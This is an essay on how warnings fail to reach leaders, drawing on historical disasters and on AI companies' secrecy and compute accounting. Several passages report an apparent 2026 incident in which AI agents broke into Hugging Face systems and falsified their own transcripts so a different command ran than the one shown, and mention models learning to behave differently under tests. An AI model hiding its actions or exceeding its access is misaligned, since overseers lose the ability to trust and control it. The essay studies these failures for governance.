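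Leaks worry companies for a similar reason. The Wall Street Journal reported, in the story carried by Hindustan Times, that the internal designs of OpenAI's models were among the company's most closely guarded secrets. Stealing a model means copying an enormous file, but an employee can reveal the idea behind a design in one conversation. Some findings, such as a new way to break the encryption that banks rely on, are also dangerous in themselves, and each additional person who knows them might reveal them.

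Lawyers may also restrict internal reports to protect legal privilege, which lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. The company can lose that protection by passing a report around. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, partly because the bank had shared it with about fifty employees. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing reports at all, or limited who in the victim company could read them.

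After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside experts assist its outside lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement to support a claim of legal privilege. But OpenAI also published a long technical account, and there is no public sign that the lawyers kept anything from its executives.

### Why full access is not enough

A chief executive with clearance for every project can still miss a danger, because she cannot ask for a fact she does not know exists. The danger may also be apparent only to someone who combines facts from several compartments.

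In the earlier invented example, a developer's model broke into a copy of a small firm's network in twelve of twenty attempts. Suppose the research team knows that this model keeps working on a hard problem for days, where earlier models gave up, and the infrastructure team knows that the test machines can reach the internet through the server that supplies their software. No single one of these facts would stop a test, but together they mean that a model that can break into networks and doesn't stop trying also has a route from the test machines to the internet.

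If three facts are in three different reports, and the chief executive has an independent 30% chance of reading each report, her chance of reading all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. She has a 66% chance of reading at least one, so she will probably feel she has some idea of what is going on. To have a 50% chance of reading all three, she would need to read about 79% of such reports.

Other executives are much more likely to spot the danger if they are allowed to talk to each other. Suppose there are three reports, and each of five executives has a 30% chance of reading any given one. There is a 58% chance that every report has been read by at least one of them, so that they could put the facts together in a frank conversation. If they are banned from discussing one another's projects, one of them has to have read all three reports, and the chance of that is only 13%.

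These numbers hold only if reading one report makes nobody more likely to read the next. If reading any one of the reports led the chief executive to read the other two, her own chance of reading all three would rise from 2.7% to 66%. Clear cross-references could lead her to the other reports, but a code name that hides what a project is about makes that less likely.

The physicist Richard Feynman told a story about how secrecy nearly caused a serious accident in Groves' project. Workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee were purifying uranium without knowing what it was for. Army officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold a dangerous amount. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, so a far smaller amount in solution can start a deadly reaction. Physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory knew this, but didn't know how the plant stored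 its uranium until one of them visited and saw the tanks. Feynman then went to explain the danger, and the plant's engineers redesigned it. He was known for his storytelling and may have polished the account, but the problem he described can arise even when everyone follows the rules, as they did in his story.

The British sociologist Barry Turner found scattered knowledge of this kind behind disasters in organisations that had no secrets to protect. In a 1976 paper and the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he studied official inquiries into British accidents. In one accident, at a level crossing in Hixon, Staffordshire, in January 1968, an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer and killed eleven people. The crossing's automatic barriers gave 24 seconds' warning of a train, but the transporter needed about a minute to cross. Railway staff knew about the 24 seconds,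 and the haulage crew knew how long and slow their vehicle was. Nobody in the convoy telephoned the signalman before crossing, as a notice required drivers of such loads to do.

Turner called the time when such unnoticed warning signs build up the "incubation period" of a disaster. He argued that the people involved often have different information and so understand the same situation differently. Sharing all of it with everyone would take more time than anyone has. However, Turner studied cases that had ended in disaster, so they can't show how often information is just as scattered and no disaster follows.

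The American sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this problem "structural secrecy" in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. She meant that an organisation's structure can hide information even when nobody intends to hide it. Specialists use terms that people outside their field can't judge, summaries leave out doubts, and safety reviewers depend on documents written by the people they review. A company could abolish every code name and still have this problem. An investigator therefore has to find out whether an access rule kept a fact from the chief executive before blaming compartmentation.

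### How Truman learned of the atomic bomb

Secrecy kept facts from Harry Truman even when he led a Senate committee that investigated waste in war spending. In June 1943 he asked the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson replied that the plant was part of a secret project that Stimson personally knew about, and Truman agreed not to investigate. A month later Truman had heard enough to tell a former colleague that the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. When he asked to look into the project again in 1944, Stimson refused.

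Truman became vice-president in January 1945 and still received no briefing. President Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April. That evening, after Truman's first cabinet meeting, Stimson stayed behind to tell him about an immense project to develop a new explosive, but gave almost no details. Stimson and Groves did not explain the project properly until 25 April. In a memorandum, Stimson predicted that within four months the United States would probably have a bomb that could destroy a whole city.

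For thirteen days, Truman had the authority to learn everything about the bomb but little idea what to ask. He relied on Stimson to choose when to raise the subject. The full briefing came from two men who had spent years building the weapon and had firm views about it.

But Roosevelt had approved the project and received reports on it, so the case doesn't show that compartmentation blinds the person who sets up a secret project. Truman didn't know about it because Roosevelt and Stimson hadn't told him, and he learned that it existed within hours of taking office. The delay did little obvious harm, since the first test was still almost three months away. In a company, the closest parallels to Truman are a new chief executive and a director who joins the board halfway through a secret project. A chief executive who has run the company for years is in Roosevelt's position.

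### The model behind the July 2026 incident

The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that only a small number of OpenAI's staff had used. In a July update to its first public statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. This was a sensible precaution after the break-in, but it meant nobody could rerun the model under different conditions to find out what had triggered the attack unless someone with authority restored access. OpenAI's leaders presumably could have done so.

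The investigators from METR and Redwood Research could not question the model either. Wijk and colleagues report that their visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days on site between late July and mid-August. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the period Fortune gave, but almost every transcript the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

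The data arrived in stages, so the investigators' successive drafts give a rare measure of what partial access costs:

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first and some 200 more later; the full message-board record came late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity | Much more about the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
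| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all, covering a little over 90% of message-board activity | Agents had falsified parts of their own records |

The investigators found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts that the agents had made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. Most of these were small tests of the technique. An executive who relied on the investigators' draft of 7 August would not have known about this and would have had no reason from the draft to ask.

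Secrecy explains only part of the delay. The agents had left over a million message-board entries, OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, and the company told the investigators that assembling everything they wanted would take much longer. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, but the company allowed thirty in the public version. Its executives could therefore read a fuller account than the public could, though it isn't known whether they did.

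Later agreements keep some of these limits. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Anthropic has promised METR access similar to an employee's, but Hindustan Times noted an exception for model architectures. A board that relies on the published versions of outside reports will have the same gaps in its knowledge as the public.

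### The restricted cryptography findings

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. According to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the US National Security Agency had asked that only narrowly defined teams do such work, in close coordination with the agency.

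The case for secrecy is strong here, because a published method could help attackers before the rest of the world has replaced the weak systems. But within a company, an evaluation team without clearance might rate a model's cyber abilities without knowing about the most dangerous ones. A chief executive who read only that team's report would then greatly underestimate the model's abilities, even though the team had reported honestly.

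Neither company has disclosed who is cleared, but their leaders almost certainly know the main point. Both companies are moving their systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and a company seldom commits to such a disruptive change without senior approval. Because the discovery dates are secret, outsiders can't work out how long the news took to reach the leaders.

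### Warnings that secrecy did not stop

Several well-documented warnings at OpenAI reached leaders despite any internal secrecy. The two employees who complained about poor monitoring, and whose complaint House Democrats took up, had emailed top executives. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) relies on messages that The New York Times had seen, so it is better evidence than the lawmakers' letter. The employees said that no new security measures followed. According to The Indian Express, other staff had been raising concerns about weak security with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

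Information also reached leaders once the Hugging Face attack had become a crisis. OpenAI said that teams from across the company reported regularly to executives, and that the board's Safety and Security Committee received regular briefings on the new controls. OpenAI's later changes to its incident response cover when staff must escalate a problem, which teams must take part and who may stop a run. These changes suggest that the company attributed its earlier failure mainly to poor coordination rather than to limits on who was cleared to see information.

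This evidence is skewed toward warnings that people sent in writing, because a missed connection between two secret projects leaves no record. Still, no public account from an AI company shows anyone citing secrecy to refuse a chief executive's request for a safety finding. Ordinary delegation may keep more from leaders than access rules do. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of OpenAI's day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

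## Leaders who misjudged their own organisations

AI companies rarely release the messages that would show who told whom about a problem. Investigators of older accidents and scandals could often read such messages and question the people who wrote them, so those cases show more precisely how far a warning got.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and the night had been freezing.

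Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had seen the forecast the previous afternoon. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight more soot than ever had leaked past a seal. In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. One manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, said he was "appalled", and another, Lawrence Mulloy, argued that the data did not support the limit. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. A senior vice-president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol then recommended launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

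The decision to launch belonged to officials above Marshall, chiefly Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the decision not to take the matter to Aldrich was his. Late that night he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that managers at his level had resolved the issue. Aldrich, Moore and two other senior officials all said they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

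The commission concluded that the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems rather than pass them on. The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the same evidence and put more of the blame on years of poor technical judgement about a joint that NASA and Thiokol knew to be faulty. Some of the testimony supports the committee. Headquarters staff had reviewed the joint with Marshall in the summer of 1985, and NASA kept flying. A formal launch restriction had applied since that July, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. But Moore and Aldrich did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

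Managers also believed the shuttle was much safer than engineers did. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

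The estimates for the main engines alone were just as far apart:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers' managers gave an estimate over 300 times lower than the engineers did. But engineers also disagreed among themselves, and the estimate from those at Rocketdyne was closer to management's than to that of the Marshall engineers.

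The first 24 shuttle flights all returned safely, but this could not settle the argument. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe returns. If it was 1 in 100,000, as management claimed, 24 safe returns were practically certain. The record therefore favoured management's figure by only about 1.3 to 1, although it must have felt like much stronger evidence. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

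### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, seventeen years later. A large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

The engineers assessing the damage wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. Three separate requests for images began moving up through NASA, and a manager, Wayne Hale, asked the Defense Department to begin planning. NASA withdrew his request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and none of them reported one, but she did not ask the team analysing the strike. Ham has said publicly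 that she did not know these engineers wanted images. SpaceRef transcribed a later interview in which she gave reporters her own account.

The engineers thought management had turned down their request, but the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's. They also heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for the images, which was difficult because they needed the images to show how bad the damage was. One of their leaders, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

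Without images, the team relied on a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had calibrated it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. On 24 January the team presented its results to Don McCormack, a manager. In the title of one slide, the team wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", but in the last line it wrote that the foam was far bigger than anything in the tests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) includes a critique of this slide by Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting information. The board found it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

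An hour later McCormack had about three minutes to describe the findings to Ham's team, without the slides. The original briefing had taken 40. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but when Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, he agreed. The official minutes omitted the foam. On 29 January William Readdy, the head of spaceflight at headquarters, accepted an offer of military images. He understood that there was no safety issue, so he accepted only at low priority, and nobody took any images.

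Senior managers therefore knew about the strike within a day or so, but they didn't learn how little the analysis could be trusted. Ouchi's questionnaires suggested that a measurable result passes through a hierarchy more easily than a judgement. In this case, the conclusion that there was "no safety-of-flight issue" reached headquarters without most of the doubts.

The investigators blamed NASA's culture and structure for the accident as much as the foam. They also rejected the excuse that managers had not heard the engineers' concerns, because the managers had hardly asked. But the engineers themselves had concluded that the damage did not endanger the crew, and Rocha confirmed this in writing on 26 January. If Ham had asked them whether Columbia was safe, they would probably have said yes, but still asked for pictures.

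### General Motors

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors cars turned too easily. A knee or a heavy key ring could switch off the engine while the car was moving, and the airbags then failed to inflate in a crash. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014. It at first linked 13 deaths to the defect, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

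GM's board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Lower-level employees had known about the switch from the start. An early engineer called it "the switch from hell", as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch* recounted. In February 2005 GM warned dealers that drivers might switch off the ignition by accident and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings, but it did not warn drivers directly. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (2014) also describes a presentation to a review committee that March, which listed two "Best Solutions",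 neither of which improved the switch.

Many of those involved treated the stalling as an inconvenience, because a driver could still steer and brake, and did not connect it with the airbags failing to deploy. A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal crash made the connection in 2007, years before GM's investigators did. In 2006 the switch's design engineer approved a stronger version without changing the part number. As a result, investigators could not understand why newer cars had fewer problems until an expert working for a victim's family took the switches apart in 2013.

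The problem with GM's ignition switch went through what Valukas called an "astonishing number of committees", but he could not establish who had made the decisions. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan, leaves the room and does nothing. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* also describes the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at others. Nobody in such meetings needs to hide the problem from the chief executive, because each person can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

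Mary Barra became GM's chief executive in January 2014. Valukas found that she had heard the previous December that staff were analysing a problem with the Cobalt, and that she learned of the recall on 31 January, after a committee had decided on it. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that GM's lawyers had failed to act on warnings that the company might face punitive damages. Their head, the general counsel, did not hear about the problem until February.

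According to Automotive World, Barra stressed that the report had found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that employees had traded safety against cost. These findings call for caution, partly because Valukas chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety complained in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weak switch, and had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to the regulator. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) added that he had omitted material showing that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case and admitted that it had misled its regulator and the public. Prosecutors dated the concealment from the spring of 2012, so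 the finding of no conspiracy fits the early years better than the last two.

### Nokia

Nokia sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007, when Apple introduced the iPhone. Six years later it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy studied the years from 2005 to 2010 in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), using 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

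They found that top and middle managers were both afraid, but of different things. Top managers were afraid of competitors and of disappointing investors. They pressed for new phones quickly and didn't want to admit in public that Nokia's operating system, Symbian, was inferior. Middle managers were afraid of top managers, some of whom had a reputation for shouting, and of losing status or resources to colleagues. They knew that Symbian was hard to improve and that many schedules were unrealistic, but they kept quiet or promised to meet the schedules because someone else would get the project if they refused.

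Top managers knew that Nokia needed a better operating system, but they misjudged how soon their staff could deliver it, so they kept putting effort into new phone models that used the old one. Middle managers did not pass the warning up, for reasons much like those in the wider research on silence at work. This study also explains why the leaders were so impatient.

Vuori and Huy interviewed people after Nokia had lost. Middle managers might prefer to remember being afraid to speak rather than being wrong about Symbian, and top managers might prefer to remember being misled. Some interviewees referred the researchers to others, who may have shared their view of events. The researchers also had no comparable interviews from a successful rival, where managers may have been just as frightened. Nokia could have lost even with perfectly informed leaders, because Apple and Google attracted app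 developers.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen differs from the other cases because some employees deliberately hid the truth. The company admitted in September 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls up for the test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. In a plea agreement with US prosecutors, Volkswagen accepted that the scheme began around 2006, when supervisors realised they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and sell well.

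It is still disputed when Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive from 2007 to 2015, learned about this. Two events matter most:

| Date | What prosecutors allege | What Volkswagen or Winterkorn has answered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | A memo told him about suspicious road tests in the United States and a possible inquiry into test-detecting software | Volkswagen confirmed that the memo was in his weekend mail, but had no record of whether he read it |
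| July 2015 | Employees explained the cheating at a meeting, and he let them go on deceiving American regulators | Volkswagen described a discussion on the fringes of a regular meeting, and doubted that those present understood that the software was illegal |

Winterkorn resigned within a week of the scandal breaking and denies wrongdoing. He told a German parliamentary committee in 2017 that he had not heard the term "defeat device", the legal name for such software, before September 2015. It is unclear from the May memo alone whether he read and understood it. If he did, his later statements were false. If he never opened it, he was like the chief executive in the earlier invented example who leaves the full report unread.

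American prosecutors charged Winterkorn with fraud and conspiracy in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His trial in Braunschweig, Germany, opened in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health, and the court suspended the case in 2025. The same court had convicted four other former managers and engineers in May 2025 and sent two of them to prison. By the end of 2025 no criminal court had ruled on what Winterkorn knew. In 2021 he had agreed to pay the company about €11 million, after lawyers hired by its supervisory board concluded that he had failed to investigate promptly once the subject came up in July 2015, which is a much weaker finding than that he knew about the fraud.

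### What asking would have achieved

Each group of leaders had seen something reassuring. NASA's managers had received signed certificates that Challenger was ready to fly and, for Columbia, an analysis that found no safety issue. GM's executives had committees that had already handled the problem, Nokia's had schedules that middle managers had agreed to, and Volkswagen's had cars that passed every official test. Leaders who receive a good report have little reason to ask for more, though they might ask why if they received no report at all.

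The cases differ in how much a direct question would have helped. The last column is a judgement from the evidence above, and no inquiry tested it:

| Case | How long the working level had the warning | Would a direct question have uncovered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Less than a day for the forecast, years for the damaged seals | Almost certainly, since the engineers were eager to explain |
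| Columbia | About two weeks | Partly, since the engineers had doubts but had found no danger |
| General Motors | About 11 years | Probably not at first, since nobody had the whole picture |
| Nokia | Several years | Doubtful, since an honest answer could cost a manager his project |
| Volkswagen | About 9 years | Not if the leader asked those who had hidden the software |

If Aldrich had telephoned Lund or Boisjoly the night before the launch, he could have heard the objection within minutes. At GM, even a determined chief executive would have needed someone to compare the switches, the crash reports and the airbag design. At Volkswagen, an independent road test was more useful than any conversation, and road tests by West Virginia University revealed the cars' excess emissions.

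### Why the warnings look clearer now

All five cases were studied because they ended in failure. Commissions don't investigate flights that return safely after managers overrule an engineer, so these cases can't show how often suppressed warnings are right. Mulloy's six waivers are rare examples of the missing cases. For each of those flights, NASA set aside a formal restriction imposed because of the O-rings, and the crew returned safely.

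NASA's leaders also had many other possible dangers to worry about. By 2003 the shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. A manager would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to spend an hour on each waiver. Investigators have an easier task because they know after an accident which waiver to read.

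Knowing the outcome also distorts people's judgement of how likely it was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Whichever outcome he told them had happened, they tended to judge that it had been more likely beforehand. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The Columbia investigators heard a talk on hindsight bias during their inquiry.

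The Challenger telephone conference shows how hard it is to correct for hindsight. Thiokol's engineers compared the coldest flight, which had the worst soot, with a flight at 75°F that also had some. That comparison could easily make temperature look unimportant, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern. After the accident, the commission looked at all the earlier flights and found O-ring damage on all four with O-rings at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. The warning that Marshall's managers heard was therefore weaker than it now seems, but stronger evidence was already in the files, and nobody on the call had compiled it.

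The inquiries' findings still stand despite these biases. Reinartz did decide not to tell Aldrich, and Rocha did not send his email. But the cases are much better evidence of how a warning can get lost than of how often warnings get lost or how often leaders should act on the ones they receive.

### An organisation where bad news travelled

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also examined organisations that had handled dangerous technology well, including Naval Reactors, which builds and oversees the nuclear power plants of US Navy ships. By 2003 these plants had run for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. The board credited habits such as reporting problems promptly through more than one channel and insisting on hearing minority opinions. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for its weaknesses themselves.

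Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for more than thirty years, had set up many of these channels. He kept representatives at shipyards and contractors who reported to him directly. According to *The Rickover Effect* (1992), by his former technical director Theodore Rockwell, typists at headquarters made a pink carbon copy of everything they typed, including drafts. Rickover went through the copies every day, so he could see a problem before the managers below him had decided how to describe it.

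Rickover was also famously harsh, and many people feared him. His case doesn't fit the usual lesson from Nokia, that frightening bosses hear only good news. Perhaps his staff expected him to find out about problems anyway, which made hiding one more dangerous than reporting it. Nokia's middle managers, by contrast, could expect that nobody would notice they had been too optimistic until a schedule slipped.

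Even this programme missed a cheating ring at one of its nuclear training sites in South Carolina, where sailors had passed around exam answers for at least seven years before the Navy uncovered it in 2014. Naval Reactors also works with a well-understood technology that changes slowly, and it can refuse to let a ship sail. The investigators chose the programme for its record, so it is as much a selected case as the failures.

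### Are AI companies different?

The companies that develop the leading AI models are younger and much smaller than most of these organisations. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July 2026, while GM had more than 200,000 when it recalled the Cobalt. Fewer layers of management mean fewer managers who might fail to pass on a warning. AI companies also have fewer long-standing committees, and a researcher who quits can usually find another well-paid job. That was harder for a manager at Nokia, which was by far the largest technology company in Finland. The open petition at OpenAI suggests that many of its employees are less afraid than the people Vuori and Huy interviewed.

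But the Challenger objection stopped at one step, between Reinartz and Aldrich, who spoke on the telephone that night, rather than fading gradually over many layers. A flat company has steps like that too. In OpenAI's message-board case, one team knew about the agents' activity for weeks before the leaders of incident response did, though the company was a small fraction of GM's size.

Technical expertise at the top is not a reliable protection either. Researchers lead several AI companies, and they can question test results that a chief executive trained in finance could not. Yet Mulloy understood the booster well, which is partly why he could argue so effectively against Thiokol's engineers. Winterkorn had a doctorate in metal physics and a reputation for checking the smallest details of a car. Expertise helps leaders who ask for the evidence, but it can also make leaders too confident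 about a problem they only partly understand.

The two shuttle cases are the most similar to a decision about releasing an AI model. In both, technically trained managers with a schedule to keep had to judge a danger from a few tests made under different conditions. An AI company that has released ten models without a disaster is also in a similar position to NASA after 24 flights. Its record rules out a very high risk of catastrophe, but gives little evidence of whether the risk per release is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

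GM's history fits AI companies less well, because they replace their products too quickly for a defect to spend a decade passing through committees. But a dangerous finding could still go to the wrong team if someone files it as an ordinary bug, much as GM's staff treated stalling as an inconvenience. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised a test, whereas an AI model can learn during training to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone having planned it. The company's leaders would then see reassuring results, as Volkswagen's did, and might have no engineer who knew the results were misleading.

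## Counting compute and safety staff

An accurate figure for the share of compute that an AI company uses for safety can still mislead its leaders, as the official emissions results did at Volkswagen. Engineers can honestly calculate the share in several ways, and the answers may differ by a factor of five. An executive who hears "10%" may not know which calculation produced it.

### From a contract to a safety job

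Suppose a developer has contracts for 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 are installed and working. Leadership grants 6,000 of the working chips to safety teams and the rest to everyone else. The table shows what happens to the chips after that. In the rows on useful arithmetic, a chip running at 40% of its theoretical maximum counts as 0.4 of a chip.

| What the company counts | Whole company | Safety teams | Safety share |
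|---|---|---|---|
| Chips granted | 60,000 | 6,000 | 10% |
| Chips in use, on average | 54,000 | 3,600 | 6.7% |
| Useful arithmetic | 21,600 | 900 | 4.2% |
| Useful arithmetic, leaving out safety jobs that mainly serve products | 21,600 | 450 | 2.1% |

An executive could truthfully report any of these shares, or get 6% by comparing the 6,000 chips with the 100,000 under contract. In this invented example, safety teams run many small experiments, which leave chips idle between jobs and use them less efficiently than one large training run. If the safety teams ran large jobs, the first three shares would be much closer together.

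Contracts for compute often don't specify a number of chips. *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* lists OpenAI's commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. To estimate the number of chips, someone has to assume a price, a power draw per chip and a delivery date. Contracts of this size run for years, so many of the chips may not exist yet. A company may or may not count those chips when it says how much compute it has "secured".

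Installed chips are easier to count, but people can still reach different totals. Nvidia's GB200 module combines two GPUs, the usual type of AI chip, with one ordinary processor. If the purchasing team counts modules and the infrastructure team counts GPUs, their totals will differ by a factor of two. A simple count also does not distinguish old chips from new ones. Nvidia's H100 can do about three times as much arithmetic per second as its predecessor, the A100, so 1,000 A100s have roughly a third of the capacity of 1,000 H100s.

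Chips also break down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of a Meta training run on about 16,000 H100s, in which the run stopped 466 times, about once every three hours and mostly without warning. Meta's engineers still kept it productive more than 90% of the time, but a less experienced team could lose far more time, and that loss would not appear in any budget.

A chip in use may also be doing very little. Nvidia's monitoring tool reports a "GPU utilisation" percentage, which is the share of time the chip was running at least one program. A chip that runs a trivial program all day scores 100%. An executive who sees that number on a dashboard could easily conclude that the company has no capacity to spare.

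For training runs, engineers prefer a stricter measure that Google researchers proposed in *PaLM* (2022). They multiply the number of operations the model needs for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens it processes per second, and compare the result with the most the chips could do:

utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second)

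Each of Meta's chips performed about 400 trillion useful operations per second, or 40% of its peak of 989 trillion. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model and estimated 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Nobody gets close to 100%, because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. Google also reported 58% for the same PaLM run, using a measure that includes calculations the chips repeated to save memory, so two engineers could correctly report different figures from the same logs.

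These figures all describe single large training runs, and the newest is from 2024. No current figure for the whole fleet of a leading AI company seems to be public. A fleet-wide figure would probably be lower, because a fleet also runs small experiments and generates text for users, and chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching data.

Companies also mostly keep secret how they divide their compute between research and serving users. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research money paid for experiments rather than the final training of released models. The split may well have changed, and there seems to be no comparable public estimate for 2026. The split matters because safety teams usually get their chips from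 the research budget. If they received 10% of research compute, that would be about 7% of all compute under the 2024 split, but only 4% at a company that used 40% of its compute for research.

Finally, someone has to decide which computing jobs count as "safety". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) lists training models on human feedback as one of three lines of work for OpenAI's alignment team at the time. The same technique makes ChatGPT polite and useful, so almost any training run for a product could count as alignment. If leaders set a target for safety compute, teams could meet it without lying by relabelling runs they had already planned.

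### Quarterly budgets and "flex" requests

OpenAI sets compute budgets every quarter and allows "flex" requests in between, which is a sensible way to run a laboratory because research is unpredictable. Leaders can move chips each quarter to whatever looks promising, and flex requests cover ideas that come up after the budget is set.

But a team's share can shrink under this system without anyone deciding to cut it. A fleet that grows 2.5-fold in a year grows by about 26% in a quarter. If a safety team keeps the same number of chips, its share of the total falls by a fifth in three months. The budget would show the team's allocation as unchanged, so an executive would have to compare it with the size of the fleet to notice the drop.

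A team that expects its requests for more compute to be refused will plan smaller experiments and stop asking. Its use then matches its allocation almost exactly, so to leadership it looks like a team with all the compute it needs. To find out whether it does, leaders would have to ask what the team would do with ten times as many chips, because utilisation reports don't cover that.

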